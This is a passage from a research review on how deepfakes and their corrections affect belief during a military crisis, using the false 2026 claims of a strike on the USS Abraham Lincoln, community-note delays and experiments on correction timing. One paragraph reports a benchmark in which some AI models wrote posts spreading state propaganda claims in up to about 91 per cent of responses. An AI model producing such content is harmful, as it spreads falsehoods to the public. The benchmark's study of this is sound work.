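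Some participants read a media literacy warning before the video, with tips on questioning sources and spotting invented news. Others read a fact-check right after the video that refuted its statements point by point, in the format professional fact-checkers use. The researchers questioned people at the start and again two and five days later.

Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politician still fell. It fell most among supporters, since opponents already had a low opinion of the politician. The fact-check made people even less likely to believe the video but did not repair the politician's reputation. The media literacy warning had almost no effect. Seeing the video twice lowered opinions further in the United States but did not make the video more believable.

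Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. This was new. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024 and found that none had measured effects later than immediately after viewing. The review raised concerns about a *sleeper effect*, in which a message gains influence over time because people remember its content but forget why they dismissed it. The Pelosi and Buma videos showed no such effect, but participants saw them only once or twice, whereas people following a war would probably see a clip every day. Even if the damage fades within a few days, that is too late for a government that has to decide on retaliation the same evening.

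In another study, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fabricated evidence of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal involving an innocent politician. The fake videos worsened attitudes, emotions and voting intentions toward the politician, but a journalistic fact-check reduced the harm substantially and in some cases eliminated it. The two studies differ in country, politician and type of accusation, and no experiment has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which result is typical. The Pelosi and Buma fakes were deliberately out of character, and viewers mostly disbelieved them before reading any fact-check, so there may have been little false belief for the fact-check to remove, only dislike.

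The labels that platforms attach to posts have smaller effects. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments, and lowered people's stated willingness to share the posts by even less. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the generic warning alone lowered guilt ratings by 0.95 standard deviations. The studies measured different outcomes, but the gap in effect sizes is large enough to suggest that results from laboratory warnings overstate the effect of the labels people see online. Spearing and colleagues make a related point about their own warning, which participants had to view for at least five seconds before the video began.

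### Whether video persuades more than text

Much of the alarm about deepfakes rests on the idea that people believe video more readily than text. If they do, findings about written misinformation would understate the problem in a crisis full of video.

Only six of the 22 studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed compared deepfakes with the same falsehood in another form. Two found that people rated deepfakes as more vivid and credible than text or text with a photo. Two others found that deepfakes were no more credible, and the last two found that they were no more effective than text at creating false memories. Ching and colleagues concluded that speculation about deepfakes had gone far beyond the evidence.

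The best-known experiments are now dated. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with an actor and industry partners to produce videos of fake political scandals, and found them about as credible as the same stories in text or audio. The experiments ran in the autumn of 2020, according to a Washington University in St. Louis news release, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

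In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, which they later extended with deepfakes made using 2023 tools, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) asked 2,215 people to tell real speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump from fabricated ones. In the first experiment, people were right 57 per cent of the time from a transcript, 64 per cent from silent video, 81 per cent from audio and 86 per cent from video with sound. People relied more on how the politicians spoke than on what they said, so video gave them more chances to catch a fake.

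That result covers only detection, and a video can do damage without fooling anyone, as the Pelosi video did. It also depends on flaws in the fakes. When Groh and colleagues replaced voice actors with synthetic speech, viewers' accuracy on the deepfakes fell from 83 to 72 per cent. Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers did worse than chance on clips that AI had generated from text, although those clips were not political speeches. If video was no more convincing than text in 2020 partly because viewers could spot its flaws, that reason is weaker now.

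More recent comparisons of fake video and text are still mixed. In Dan's experiment, fake videos damaged the politician, whether they were deepfakes or ordinary edits, but text-only fakes didn't. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment with home-made deepfakes of Irish politicians, which presented the same invented stories as video, audio or text. As the title suggests, the deepfakes could mislead people, but they may not have misled them more than plain text did.

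*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) reports the comparison closest to a military crisis. In the experiment, 982 Americans saw false claims about either the disappearance of the airliner MH370 or Russia's invasion of Ukraine, presented as text, with AI-generated still images, or with real video taken out of context. The visual versions weren't generally more persuasive than text. The out-of-context video was more credible and engaging than text only for the Ukraine claims, and fact-checks worked about equally well against every format. Borenstein and colleagues also found that real images with false captions were over-represented in posts about conflict. On this evidence, a government preparing for a crisis should worry at least as much about real footage taken out of context as about deepfakes.

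### Explosions, fear and people who have taken sides

Nearly all of these videos show a person confessing, accusing someone or giving a shocking speech, and the question afterwards is what viewers think of the speaker, whom they may never have heard of. Wartime fakes more often show a burning ship, wreckage or bodies, and the question is whether to retaliate.

It isn't obvious whether a fake video of an attack would be harder or easier to correct than a fake confession. An explosion can seem to explain a closed airport or a silent radio, which would help the false belief outlast a retraction. But an event is also easier to check. A navy can show that a carrier is undamaged by sailing it into port, while it is very hard to prove that a private confession never took place.

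Two studies come closer to scenes of destruction. One, *False failures, real distrust*, used a deepfake of an infrastructure failure. Americans who watched it distrusted their government slightly more than those who didn't (3.48 against 3.19 on the study's scale), while in Singapore it made no difference. This comparison doesn't show how much trust a correction would restore.

In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, some people read a call to action on its own, and others read it with a highly realistic AI-generated picture of a disaster, which was either labeled as AI-made or unlabeled. Support for climate action dropped when people suspected that the picture was artificial. If the same holds in war, an AI-made picture of a real bombing could reduce sympathy for the victims once someone exposes it as AI-made, a risk that the photograph of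 the kneeling pilot in Kuwait also carried.

None of these experiments made anyone afraid. Participants spent a few minutes at a computer, usually for a pound or two, and their answers could not hurt them. Someone who has just watched what looks like a missile landing in their own city might keep believing the clip after being told it is fake, or might check it more carefully than a paid volunteer would. The studies don't show which is more likely.

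The studies contain only a little about people who have taken sides. Barari and colleagues found that partisans were more willing to doubt a scandal when it reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence. People at war have much stronger loyalties than voters in a primary, and some may not care whether a clip is real. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of comments on social media footage from Sudan's war, labels commenters "indifferent" if they treated whether the footage was real as irrelevant.

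The Pelosi and Buma study also suggests that opinion of an enemy may be the wrong thing to measure. Opponents of the two politicians hardly changed their ratings, because the ratings were already low. A fabricated atrocity may likewise barely change a hostile public's view of the other side but still raise its support for a strike. None of the studies here included questions about the use of force.

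## How many viewers of a fake ever see the correction

Outside the laboratory, someone may see a fake video of a burning carrier on their phone and never see the navy's correction. A real case from the first days of the Iran war closely resembles the invented one, and its dates and some of its view counts are known.

### The USS Abraham Lincoln

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, someone posted a blurry clip on TikTok with an Arabic caption about Iran bombing an American aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. Malashenko (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Iranian Missile Striking Or Sinking U.S.S. 'Abraham Lincoln'*, a check for the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, found no earlier copy. The fake was online a day before Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed on 1 March that four ballistic missiles had struck the USS Abraham Lincoln.

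Kostina and Tyshchenko (2026) reported the Guards' claim on a Ukrainian news site at 17:02 in *Iran claims to have hit USS Abraham Lincoln, US issues denial*, and added the American denial as an update. In Pakistan, Aaj News' *US Central Command denies IRGC claim of strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (2026) included the denial at 9.30 p.m. If both sites give local time, the denial was public within an hour and a half of the Ukrainian report, though the Guards may have made their claim some hours earlier. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, wrote on X that "The missiles launched didn't even come close." It also posted a photograph from 28 February and a video from 1 March that showed no strike damage to the ship.

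A post on X claiming that missiles had sunk the carrier had 8 million views by midday on 2 March, according to *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (Tuquero, 2026). Central Command issued another denial that day, adding that the only carrier hit was the Shahid Bagheri, an Iranian drone carrier.

Central Command said what had happened to the ship but did not say what the clips showed, so fact-checkers had to explain the smoke. Most of the pictures were old.

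- A 13-second clip of a burning carrier had been online since 23 June 2025, when a user presented it as an Iranian strike in an earlier war. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, thought it probably came from the game Arma 3 but could not settle its origin.
- A video on Threads showed the 2020 fire on the USS Bonhomme Richard, as Thai PBS's *Claim of Iran sinking US aircraft carrier* (2026) reported.
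- AFP matched a third clip to an Instagram post of August 2025 made with Google's video model Veo 2, according to the summary in Particle.news' *U.S. Rejects Iranian Claim It Hit USS Abraham Lincoln*.
- A photograph of a wrecked deck showed the USS Forrestal after a fire in 1967. Payne (2026), in *Photo Does NOT Show Damage To The Deck*, identified it after a user posted it on 3 March.

The "sunk" clip is the exception. Malashenko noticed that aircraft on the ship's deck melted into a mass with fused wings and thought the clip looked like game footage, but could not rule out AI.

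Fifteen months before the Iran war, users had already shared the Bonhomme Richard footage as an attack on the Lincoln, that time by Yemen, and Full Fact's *Arma 3 clips and old footage shared as attacks from Yemen* (2024) corrected the claim. That correction saved the next checker some time but didn't help viewers who had never read it. Fakes also reached new viewers after the crisis had passed. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) describes an AI clip, online since at least 17 March, that a user posted as breaking news on 7 September. Lead Stories' *Old Video Does NOT Show Iranian Attack On U.S. Aircraft Carrier* (2026) reports that another AI clip, which the site had already debunked, circulated again on 3 November.

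None of these checks gives the number of views for Central Command's denial, so its audience can't be compared with the 8 million. Even a view count wouldn't show how many of the clip's viewers saw the denial, since many people who saw the denial had presumably never seen the clip. One person may also account for several views. Only X could measure how much the two audiences overlap, and it has not published that figure for the Lincoln clip.

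### A simple model

How much a correction can do depends first on how quickly the fake uses up its audience. If half of a post's views come within *h* hours, and half of the remainder in the next *h* hours, and so on, then the share of views that come before a correction at *d* hours is

share already seen = 1 − 2^(−d/h)

If a fake's views have a half-life of six hours, 29 per cent of them come within three hours and 75 per cent within twelve. Six hours is close to the figure for reposts in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), which found that misleading posts on X that later received a corrective note took an average of 6.25 hours to get half of their first 36 hours' reposts. Ordinary posts fade sooner. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) put the median half-life of a tweet's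 views at about 80 minutes.

In the best case, a correction is a label on the fake itself, and every later viewer reads it. Suppose the label removes 63 per cent of the fake's effect on each of them, as the specific warning did in the John Carter experiment. The table shows how much of the fake's total effect across all viewers the label would remove.

| Label appears after | Already seen, six-hour half-life | Effect removed | Already seen, 80-minute half-life | Effect removed |
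|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% | 56% | 41% | 37% |
| 3 hours | 29% | 45% | 79% | 13% |
| 12 hours | 75% | 16% | over 99% | almost none |
| 18 hours | 88% | 8% | over 99% | almost none |

A denial posted separately from a fake may not reach the people who saw the fake. If 30 per cent of them see the denial, and it removes 63 per cent of the fake's effect on those who do, it removes only about 19 per cent of the effect overall.

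These figures are illustrations, and the model leaves out a good deal. Views of viral posts often come in waves, as they did for the Lincoln clips, instead of fading smoothly from the first minute. A label can also slow a post's further spread, while copies of the clip on other accounts carry no label. Some viewers will hear the truth from television or a friend. The 63 per cent comes from a warning given in advance, so it may be too high for a later denial. It will also vary with what the viewer hopes is true. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian et al., 2025), a review of research on X's notes, cites a finding that notes work well against "wish" rumours (those people would like to believe), while links to related news articles work better against "dread" rumours. A burning American carrier is a wish rumour in some countries and a dread rumour in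 others.

Officials have answered a fake in well under an hour. On 22 May 2023 an image that seemed to show black smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by accounts with paid verification badges, including one posing as a Bloomberg news feed. Within about half an hour of the image starting to spread widely, the fire department in Arlington, Virginia, where the Pentagon stands, posted that there had been no explosion. American share prices dipped for a few minutes and recovered. On the 80-minute half-life, about 23 per cent of the views come in the first half-hour. But this was an easy case, because there was one picture of one building in a busy suburb, and the department that would have sent the fire engines could answer for itself. Even so, some traders seem to have sold shares before anyone had checked the image.

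### How long notes and fact-checks take

X displays a community note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X publishes the data, and researchers have used it several times to measure how long notes take to appear.

Chuai and colleagues followed 237,677 posts between October 2022 and June 2024. Half of the notes that X displayed appeared more than 18.1 hours after the post, and the average delay was 61.4 hours because some notes arrived very late. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a more recent average of 26 hours. In one of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues review, only 13.5 per cent of the notes that eventually appeared were in place by the time a post had reached half of its spread.

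*Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which examined about 30,000 notes on health posts, reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours for the ratings. Assuming the six-hour half-life, 70 per cent of views come before the first note is written, so faster rating alone could add the correction to only some of the remaining views. X has allowed AI systems to write notes since July 2025, which might shorten the wait for a first note, but people still have to rate them.

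X published 91,670, or about 11 per cent, of the 857,256 notes that users wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes the Iran war. Laprevotte attributes part of this low rate to X's main formula, which treats every new note as if it already had about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. To pass, the average of the real ratings, adjusted for each rater's habits and leanings, must reach 0.40 × (1 + 9/k), where *k* is the number of ratings. A note with nine ratings needs an average of 0.80, and a note with ninety needs 0.44. This protects against a handful of friends pushing a note through, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated. Of the older notes that would have passed with more ratings of the same kind, 44 per cent got no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

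Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. Applied to the 2025–26 data, the rule would have added 35,945 notes, which randomly chosen raters found about as helpful as the ones only X published. For notes that both systems would publish, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster. The average was 9.3 hours because the rule published some very slow notes much sooner. In the model, moving a label from 18 hours to 17 cuts the share of viewing that comes before it from 88 to 86 per cent. Most of the benefit would therefore come from posts that now get no note.

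People repost a post much less once it carries a community note. Chuai and colleagues estimate that reposts fell by 62 per cent in the following hours. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, put the drop at 46 per cent over the next two days. They tracked 40,078 posts in the spring of 2023 and compared the 6,757 that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not.

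But views, which determine exposure, fell far less. The average post with a note had 2.73 million views, and Slaughter and colleagues estimate that it would have had 2.89 million without one, a reduction of 5.5 per cent over the post's life. Views after the note fell by 13.5 per cent. Together these percentages imply that about 1.7 million of the 2.73 million views came before the note, so at most 37 per cent came with the correction attached. The share that led to someone reading the correction is lower, since some viewers scroll past it, and the figure covers only posts that got a note. Another estimate in Mohammadi and colleagues' review is worse, finding that about 80 per cent of the audience has already seen a post by the time a note appears.

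Posts that received a note within twelve hours lost about a quarter of their lifetime reposts, while those that received one after two days lost almost none. Views of the posts noted after two days grew faster than expected once the note appeared, perhaps because it drew attention to something people had stopped looking at. Slaughter and colleagues caution that these comparisons by speed are associations and may have other causes.

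Professional fact-checkers can be slower still. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check came four days after the false story first appeared, according to a study that Laprevotte cites. The Lincoln checks were much quicker, with Duke's appearing on 1 March and Tuquero's the next day. It helped that both fact-checkers had an official denial to quote and that the clips were already online.

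Somebody usually recognises a false post quickly. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study of more than 2.2 million posts in which 99.3 per cent of misleading ones had a reply debunking them within two hours, while X's notes took 24 hours on average. But those replies sit among many others, and viewers have no particular reason to open or trust them. Notes are slower but give some assurance that people on different sides accept the correction, which is hard to get in a war. Accurate notes are less likely to pass on more polarising subjects. In one report on the 2024 American presidential election, 74 per cent of accurate notes never appeared. An opponent could also try to block notes, and Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20 per cent of raters succeeded.

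### Many fakes, few checkers

The delays above come from all kinds of posts over several years. There seems to be no comparable figure for the Iran war alone, but there are measurements of how much material needed checking.

The disinformation monitor NewsGuard counted 21.9 million views on X for fabricated visuals in the first days of the war, according to Chopra's AFP report *'Narrative war'* (2026). *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and propaganda online, identified two networks of about twenty accounts each on X. Their posts drew more than 1.1 billion views in the war's first month, from 28 February to 27 March. One network of 18 accounts posted about 70 times a day and drew 13 million views daily. Many of the posts were slogans or questions, such as whether readers stood with Iran,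 so fakes drew only some of the 1.1 billion views. The fakes included AI videos of captured American soldiers and downed jets, some with millions of views and no label.

For comparison, X published about 310 notes a day on all subjects worldwide over the period Laprevotte studied. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (2026) counted more than 5,000 proposed notes that mentioned AI in the first weeks of the war. Notes mentioning AI had risen from 1.5 per cent of the total around the 2024 American election to about 8 per cent, while the share of all notes that raters found helpful had fallen. Some of the notes mentioning AI will have been wrong, because users also dismiss real footage as AI. Brookings points out that a company can move its own moderators to a crisis, but a platform that relies on volunteers has to wait for them to turn up, and X's threshold for publishing a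 note stays the same in a war.

When fakes arrive faster than people can check them, the delay keeps growing. Suppose twelve new fakes appear every hour and checkers can deal with four, taking them in order. After six hours, 48 fakes are waiting, and the newest will wait twelve hours for its turn. By then it will have had 75 per cent of its views, assuming the six-hour half-life. After twelve hours, the wait is 24 hours. Doubling the checkers cuts the wait at the six-hour mark from twelve hours to three, but it still grows for as long as the fakes keep coming. In practice, checkers pick what seems most viral or most dangerous, so the leading fakes get a quick answer and most of the others get none. ISD's *AI playing crucial role in Iranian propaganda war* (2026) reports that Joseph Bodnar, an ISD researcher, said in April that fact-checkers could not examine every post.

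Generative AI increases the rate at which new fakes appear, because making one no longer requires a film crew or suitable old footage. False text is just as easy to produce. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 AI models to write social media posts supporting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets. The most resistant model passed the claim on, intact or made worse, in 9 per cent of its responses. The least resistant did so in about 91 per cent, and a propagandist needs only one such model.

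The capacity to check claims has not grown to match, and some of it shrank during the war. Satellite companies restricted images of the region, which investigators use to test claims about damage, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). A fake satellite image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, posted by the state-linked *Tehran Times*, got almost a million views. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the institute that fakes had slowed his investigators down but had not changed how they work. Chopra adds that Google's reverse-image search sometimes attached inaccurate AI summaries to fabricated pictures, so even viewers who tried to check could be misled.

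Two things make it easier for corrections to keep up. X now automatically attaches an existing note to other posts with the same image, so checkers should need to deal with a recycled clip only once, though newly generated clips escape this if each is different. A denial of the event can also cover any number of fakes. "The Lincoln was not hit" answered the game footage, the 2020 fire and every AI version at once. Easy generation hurts most when the fakes concern many separate events, because officials must then find out the truth about each one. When they all concern one ship, the number of clips matters less to the navy than how many of their viewers the denial reaches.

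### Rules that platforms adopted during the war

On 3 March, two days after the Guards' claim about the Lincoln, X announced that creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days. Targeting revenue is sensible, because *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026), a bulletin of the European Digital Media Observatory, found that many accounts shared such videos to earn money from views, whichever side they favoured. The bulletin also reported that experts doubted the rule would solve the problem.

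The rule does nothing for people who have already seen a video, and it works only if X knows the video is synthetic. Brookings notes that X identifies synthetic videos through metadata, which users can remove, and published community notes, which are rare and late. The rule also covers only AI-generated material, so among the Lincoln fakes it would not cover the 2020 fire, the photograph of the Forrestal, or the clips if they came from a video game.

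ISD found that enforcement was uneven. An AI video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv was labeled and still had more than 11 million views, while other AI clips from the same network had no label. X later removed many of the accounts. One of them, "Times of Iran News", had changed its name 69 times and stayed up until shortly after ISD's month of monitoring ended. By then its posts had received roughly 150 million views.

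## Correcting a claim before, during or after people see it

A late note or denial reaches viewers who have already seen the fake. In the best-known experiment on timing, corrections shown after the claim worked best when researchers tested people a week later, even though people warned beforehand never have to change their minds.

### "True" and "false" tags on headlines

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, ran two nearly identical experiments with 2,683 people in all. Participants rated the accuracy of 36 social media headlines from 1 to 4. Half the headlines were true, and the fact-checking site Snopes had identified the other half as fabricated. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, a simple form of *prebunking*. A second group saw the tag with the headline, and a third saw it just after rating the headline,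 which is *debunking*. A control group saw no tags. A week later everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

| When the tag appeared | Headlines misjudged a week later, compared with no tags | Belief in false headlines a week later, compared with no tags |
|---|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other | +0.04 points (could be chance) |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer | −0.08 points |
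| After the headline | 25.3% fewer | −0.12 points |

The 25.3 per cent figure includes mistakes about true headlines, and much of the advantage of late tags came from those. For false headlines alone, the difference between a tag afterwards and a tag alongside could be due to chance. The experiments therefore show that a denial after a fake and a label on it both work better than a bare tag beforehand, but not that the denial works better than the label. Even the best timing lowered belief in false headlines by only about an eighth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4.

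Brashier and colleagues think late tags worked as feedback, showing readers whether the rating they had just given a headline was right. Earlier research on learning found that people remember feedback especially well when they were confident and wrong, or unsure and right, because the answer surprises them. A reader who sees "false" first may ignore the headline and never store it in memory as a false claim.

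The result also bears on the dispute about why retracted claims persist. Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both the claim and its correction, and that the correction fades, which resembles the retrieval-failure explanation of the warehouse-fire results. If people simply refused to change their minds, a tag before the claim should have worked best, because they would not yet have formed a belief to change.

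The feedback explanation is weaker outside the laboratory, where nobody asks people to rate what they see. Brashier and colleagues note that people who scroll without judging may form only weak first impressions, which would make a later correction less effective. This problem may matter less for a clip of a burning carrier than for an ordinary headline, since people who watch the clip have probably formed a view of it.

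### Attempts to repeat the result

The closest wartime test comes from Slovakia. In a 2026 commentary for the country's Institute for Financial Policy, Priesol, Jalakšová and colleagues describe an experiment in which 655 people judged claims about the war in Ukraine taken from disinformation websites. Two weeks later, people who had read a factual refutation after rating the claims trusted them 6.1 percentage points less than the control group did. The reduction was 4.5 points for people who read the refutation first and rated the claims straight afterwards. The refutation had no effect on people who read it but didn't see the claims until two weeks later.

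Going by these figures, showing people the claim and its refutation together matters more than which comes first. Reading the refutations first may have helped here because they contained facts, whereas Brashier and colleagues' tags contained one word.

A second experiment, with 1,266 people, covered politics, climate and health. After the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, refutations shown after the claims had a reliable effect only on health claims. According to Prague University of Economics and Business' *What Really Works Against Disinformation?*, the team ran four experiments with more than 3,000 people in total and found that corrections after a claim worked more reliably than advance warnings. The team found no sign that corrections strengthened belief in the false claims, but people who read them afterwards also trusted true statements somewhat less. Priesol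 and colleagues did not see this side effect when the refutation came first. The side effect matters in a war because people also need to believe genuine reports.

In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) found no advantage for late corrections. Their American participants read 15 headlines, three invented by the researchers, with a warning before, under or after each invented one. Two weeks later, people who had read the warning first believed the invented stories about as much as those who had read it afterwards. A warning under the headline was slightly less effective than one before it. By the end, participants accepted an average of 1.36 of the three invented stories as true.

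This study had about 140 people per group, against roughly 670 in Brashier and colleagues' experiments, and only three false headlines, so it deserves less weight. It also had no group that never saw a warning, so it can't show how much any of the warnings still helped after two weeks. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* compared the two approaches in four EU countries and found a slight advantage for debunking on some measures, but either the timing or the different content of the messages could explain it. Overall, the evidence suggests that correcting people afterwards works at least as well as warning them beforehand when they are tested a week or two later.

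### How corrections fade

*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) followed belief in corrected headlines for longer. Participants rated a set of headlines, read corrections of some of the false ones, and immediately rated them all again. They rated them a third time after a week (351 people) or a month (369 people). Some corrections repeated the false detail and marked it as false, much as a retraction does. Others gave only the true detail, or the false detail followed by the true one.

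All three formats lowered belief immediately, and the two that repeated the false detail lowered it most. Belief then rose again in every format, but after a month it was still lower than belief in uncorrected false headlines. Corrections that showed both the true and the false detail worked best after a week and after a month. Those that only marked the false detail as false lost much of their early advantage, and after a month they did no better than those that gave only the true detail. People looked at the corrections with both details for 16 seconds instead of 8, which may explain some of the benefit.

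Participants' belief in the headline stayed low if they were still certain it had been corrected, but climbed most or all of the way back to its starting point if they lost that certainty. A denial is therefore more likely to keep working if people remember it as a correction of a particular claim. For example, "The clip of the burning carrier is false; it shows a fire in San Diego in 2020" is more likely to keep working than the word "false" alone or a photograph of an undamaged ship.

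Forgetting can't fully explain why a correction's effect fades, however. *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories* (Rich and Zaragoza, 2020) found in three experiments that belief in a mistaken report rose over the two days after its correction, even though participants still remembered the correction.

Other experiments suggest that much of a correction's effect fades within one or two weeks. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people, in which fact-checks changed beliefs immediately but had largely stopped working two weeks later. *Lessons learned*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that the decline starts after about five to seven days. The researchers also sent some people reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate, without repeating the fact-check. These kept the effect going for up to two weeks,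 which makes them a cheap measure for a government that has already issued a denial.

The effect of a false claim can fade along with the effect of its correction. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, the researchers measured how much of the variation in people's reliance on a claim each factor explained, setting the other factors aside. The correction explained 49 per cent in an immediate test and 7 per cent a week later, but exposure to the claim also explained less, falling from 43 to 15 per cent. A weaker correction after a week therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people rely more on the claim.

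*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, a 2020 study, found that a fact-check lowered belief in a false claim but that part of the effect faded. In an immediate test, people who had seen the claim and then a fact-check rated their belief at 1.92, against 3.88 for people who had seen only the claim. In a later test the ratings were 3.82 and 5.06. The gap shrank from 1.96 to 1.24, so a little under two-thirds of the correction's effect survived. Corrected readers still believed the claim less than people who had never seen it, who rated it 4.29.

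Some people in the study saw only the fact-check. At the later test, their belief in the claim was 3.99, no higher than that of people who had seen neither the claim nor the fact-check. This is some reassurance for a navy whose denial reaches millions of people who had never heard of the fire.

### When the claim comes back

These experiments mostly kept the false claim away from participants between the correction and the final test. In a war, people are likely to see it again. In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, Craig and Vijaykumar (2023) tested the effect of this repeated exposure on 468 British adults during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants rated ten false claims, such as that garlic cures the disease, and then saw World Health Organization infographics that refuted all ten. Their belief in the claims fell. They then saw ten WhatsApp-style messages, five repeating a false claim and five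 repeating a correction.

Belief in the claims that the false messages repeated rose again, undoing part of the first correction's benefit within minutes. A second correction preserved the benefit of the first but did not add to it. The false messages also cited supposed research, so participants were weighing new evidence against the World Health Organization as well as hearing the claim again. An opponent who answers a denial with a new clip would be doing much the same.

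A denial therefore probably needs repeating for as long as the fake circulates. AI clips of the Lincoln on fire were still resurfacing more than six months after Central Command's denials. By then, anyone who had read those denials only once and forgotten them would have had little protection left.

### Corrections that come days late

Rich and Zaragoza also tested whether delaying a correction makes it less effective, which is a separate question from whether its effect fades over time. They found no evidence that a correction issued two days after a news story worked less well than one issued after a few minutes.

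*The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Jia, 2024) compared immediate corrections with corrections given a day or a week later. A one-day delay did not make the correction less effective. After a week, students relied on the false claim more than after a day, and in one of two studies also more than after an immediate correction. These results are tentative because the sample was only 86 students, in groups of 25 to 31, with no uncorrected group for comparison. Jia also cites work by Miller and others in which a two-day delay made no difference compared with a ten-minute one.

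Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis, by contrast, found that corrections worked less well after a delay. That finding rests largely on comparisons between different experiments, whereas Rich and Zaragoza varied the delay within their own. Most official denials in a crisis come between ten minutes and two days after the fake. If corrections at both ends of that range work about equally well, a six-hour delay probably doesn't make a denial much less persuasive to the people who read it.

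Delay still determines how many people see the fake before it is corrected, and what they do in the meantime. By the time the median first fact-check appeared, 79 per cent of the posts about political rumours had already been published, according to *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024).

### A decision the same evening

In the burning carrier case, a minister who must decide on a response at 6 p.m. has had the navy's 4 p.m. denial for two hours at most, so it does not matter for that decision if the denial's effect fades over the following week. Tests run straight after a correction, when its effect is strongest, are more relevant. The main questions are whether the denial has reached the minister and whether the minister believes it.

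The patrol-boat captain who fires at 3:20 acts before seeing any denial. Participants in Brashier and colleagues' late-tag group were in the same position when they first rated the headlines, before seeing any tags. They made the fewest mistakes a week later, but the tags came too late to help with their first ratings.

Grady and colleagues found that people who read a warning before seeing invented stories believed them less at first than people who had not yet seen a warning. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 1.28 points for stories that suited the reader's own party and 0.73 points for stories that suited the other party. Two weeks later, it had largely disappeared. When a decision must be made within minutes, a warning already in place is therefore far more useful than a later correction, even if people remember the correction just as well or better. The findings of Brashier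 and colleagues do not justify holding back a label until people have seen the post.

The findings on fading and renewed exposure apply to slower decisions, such as a parliament's vote on whether to continue a war, and to public support for the war over several weeks. If a government never repeats its denial of a fake, people who accepted the denial on the first evening could believe the fake two weeks later.

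Even for those slower decisions, a tag shown after a headline is very different from a denial issued the day after a battlefield video. Experiments with video have also left little time between the claim and the correction. Participants finished Spearing and colleagues' first experiment in about eight minutes, and Hameleers and colleagues showed their fact-check right after the video. In *Timing Matters*, Gunasekara, Sew and colleagues (2026) placed correction videos before, during or after short misinformation videos and asked 120 people how credible the claims were before and after viewing.

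None of these experiments tested a video that was corrected a day later. The two-day result for news stories is the best guide, but it is probably optimistic for war footage. Rich and Zaragoza's participants had little reason to think about the story while they waited. Someone who has seen a video of a carrier burning may rewatch it several times and argue about what their own country should do next before the denial arrives.

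## Whose correction people believe

In most of those experiments the correction came from someone with no stake in the matter, but in a war it usually comes from one of the parties. The navy whose carrier is supposedly burning knows better than anyone whether the ship is on fire, but it also has the strongest reason to lie. Researchers on persuasion therefore distinguish a source's *expertise*, its ability to know the truth, from its *trustworthiness*, its willingness to tell it.

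### Expertise and trustworthiness

In her 2012 dissertation at Texas A&M University, *Testing the role of source credibility on memory for inferences*, Guillory tested the effects of trustworthiness and expertise separately. She published three such experiments with Lisa Geraci in 2013. Participants read that someone had seen a politician accept a bribe, then read a retraction. They relied less on the bribe in later answers if the person retracting it was high in both trustworthiness and expertise, or was only more trustworthy. Greater expertise alone made no significant difference.

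Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, doubted that this was a fair test of expertise. The expert sources included the accused politician and his campaign manager, and one inexpert source was his rival's wife. These people differed more in how close they were to the events than in skill, and all of them had something to gain.

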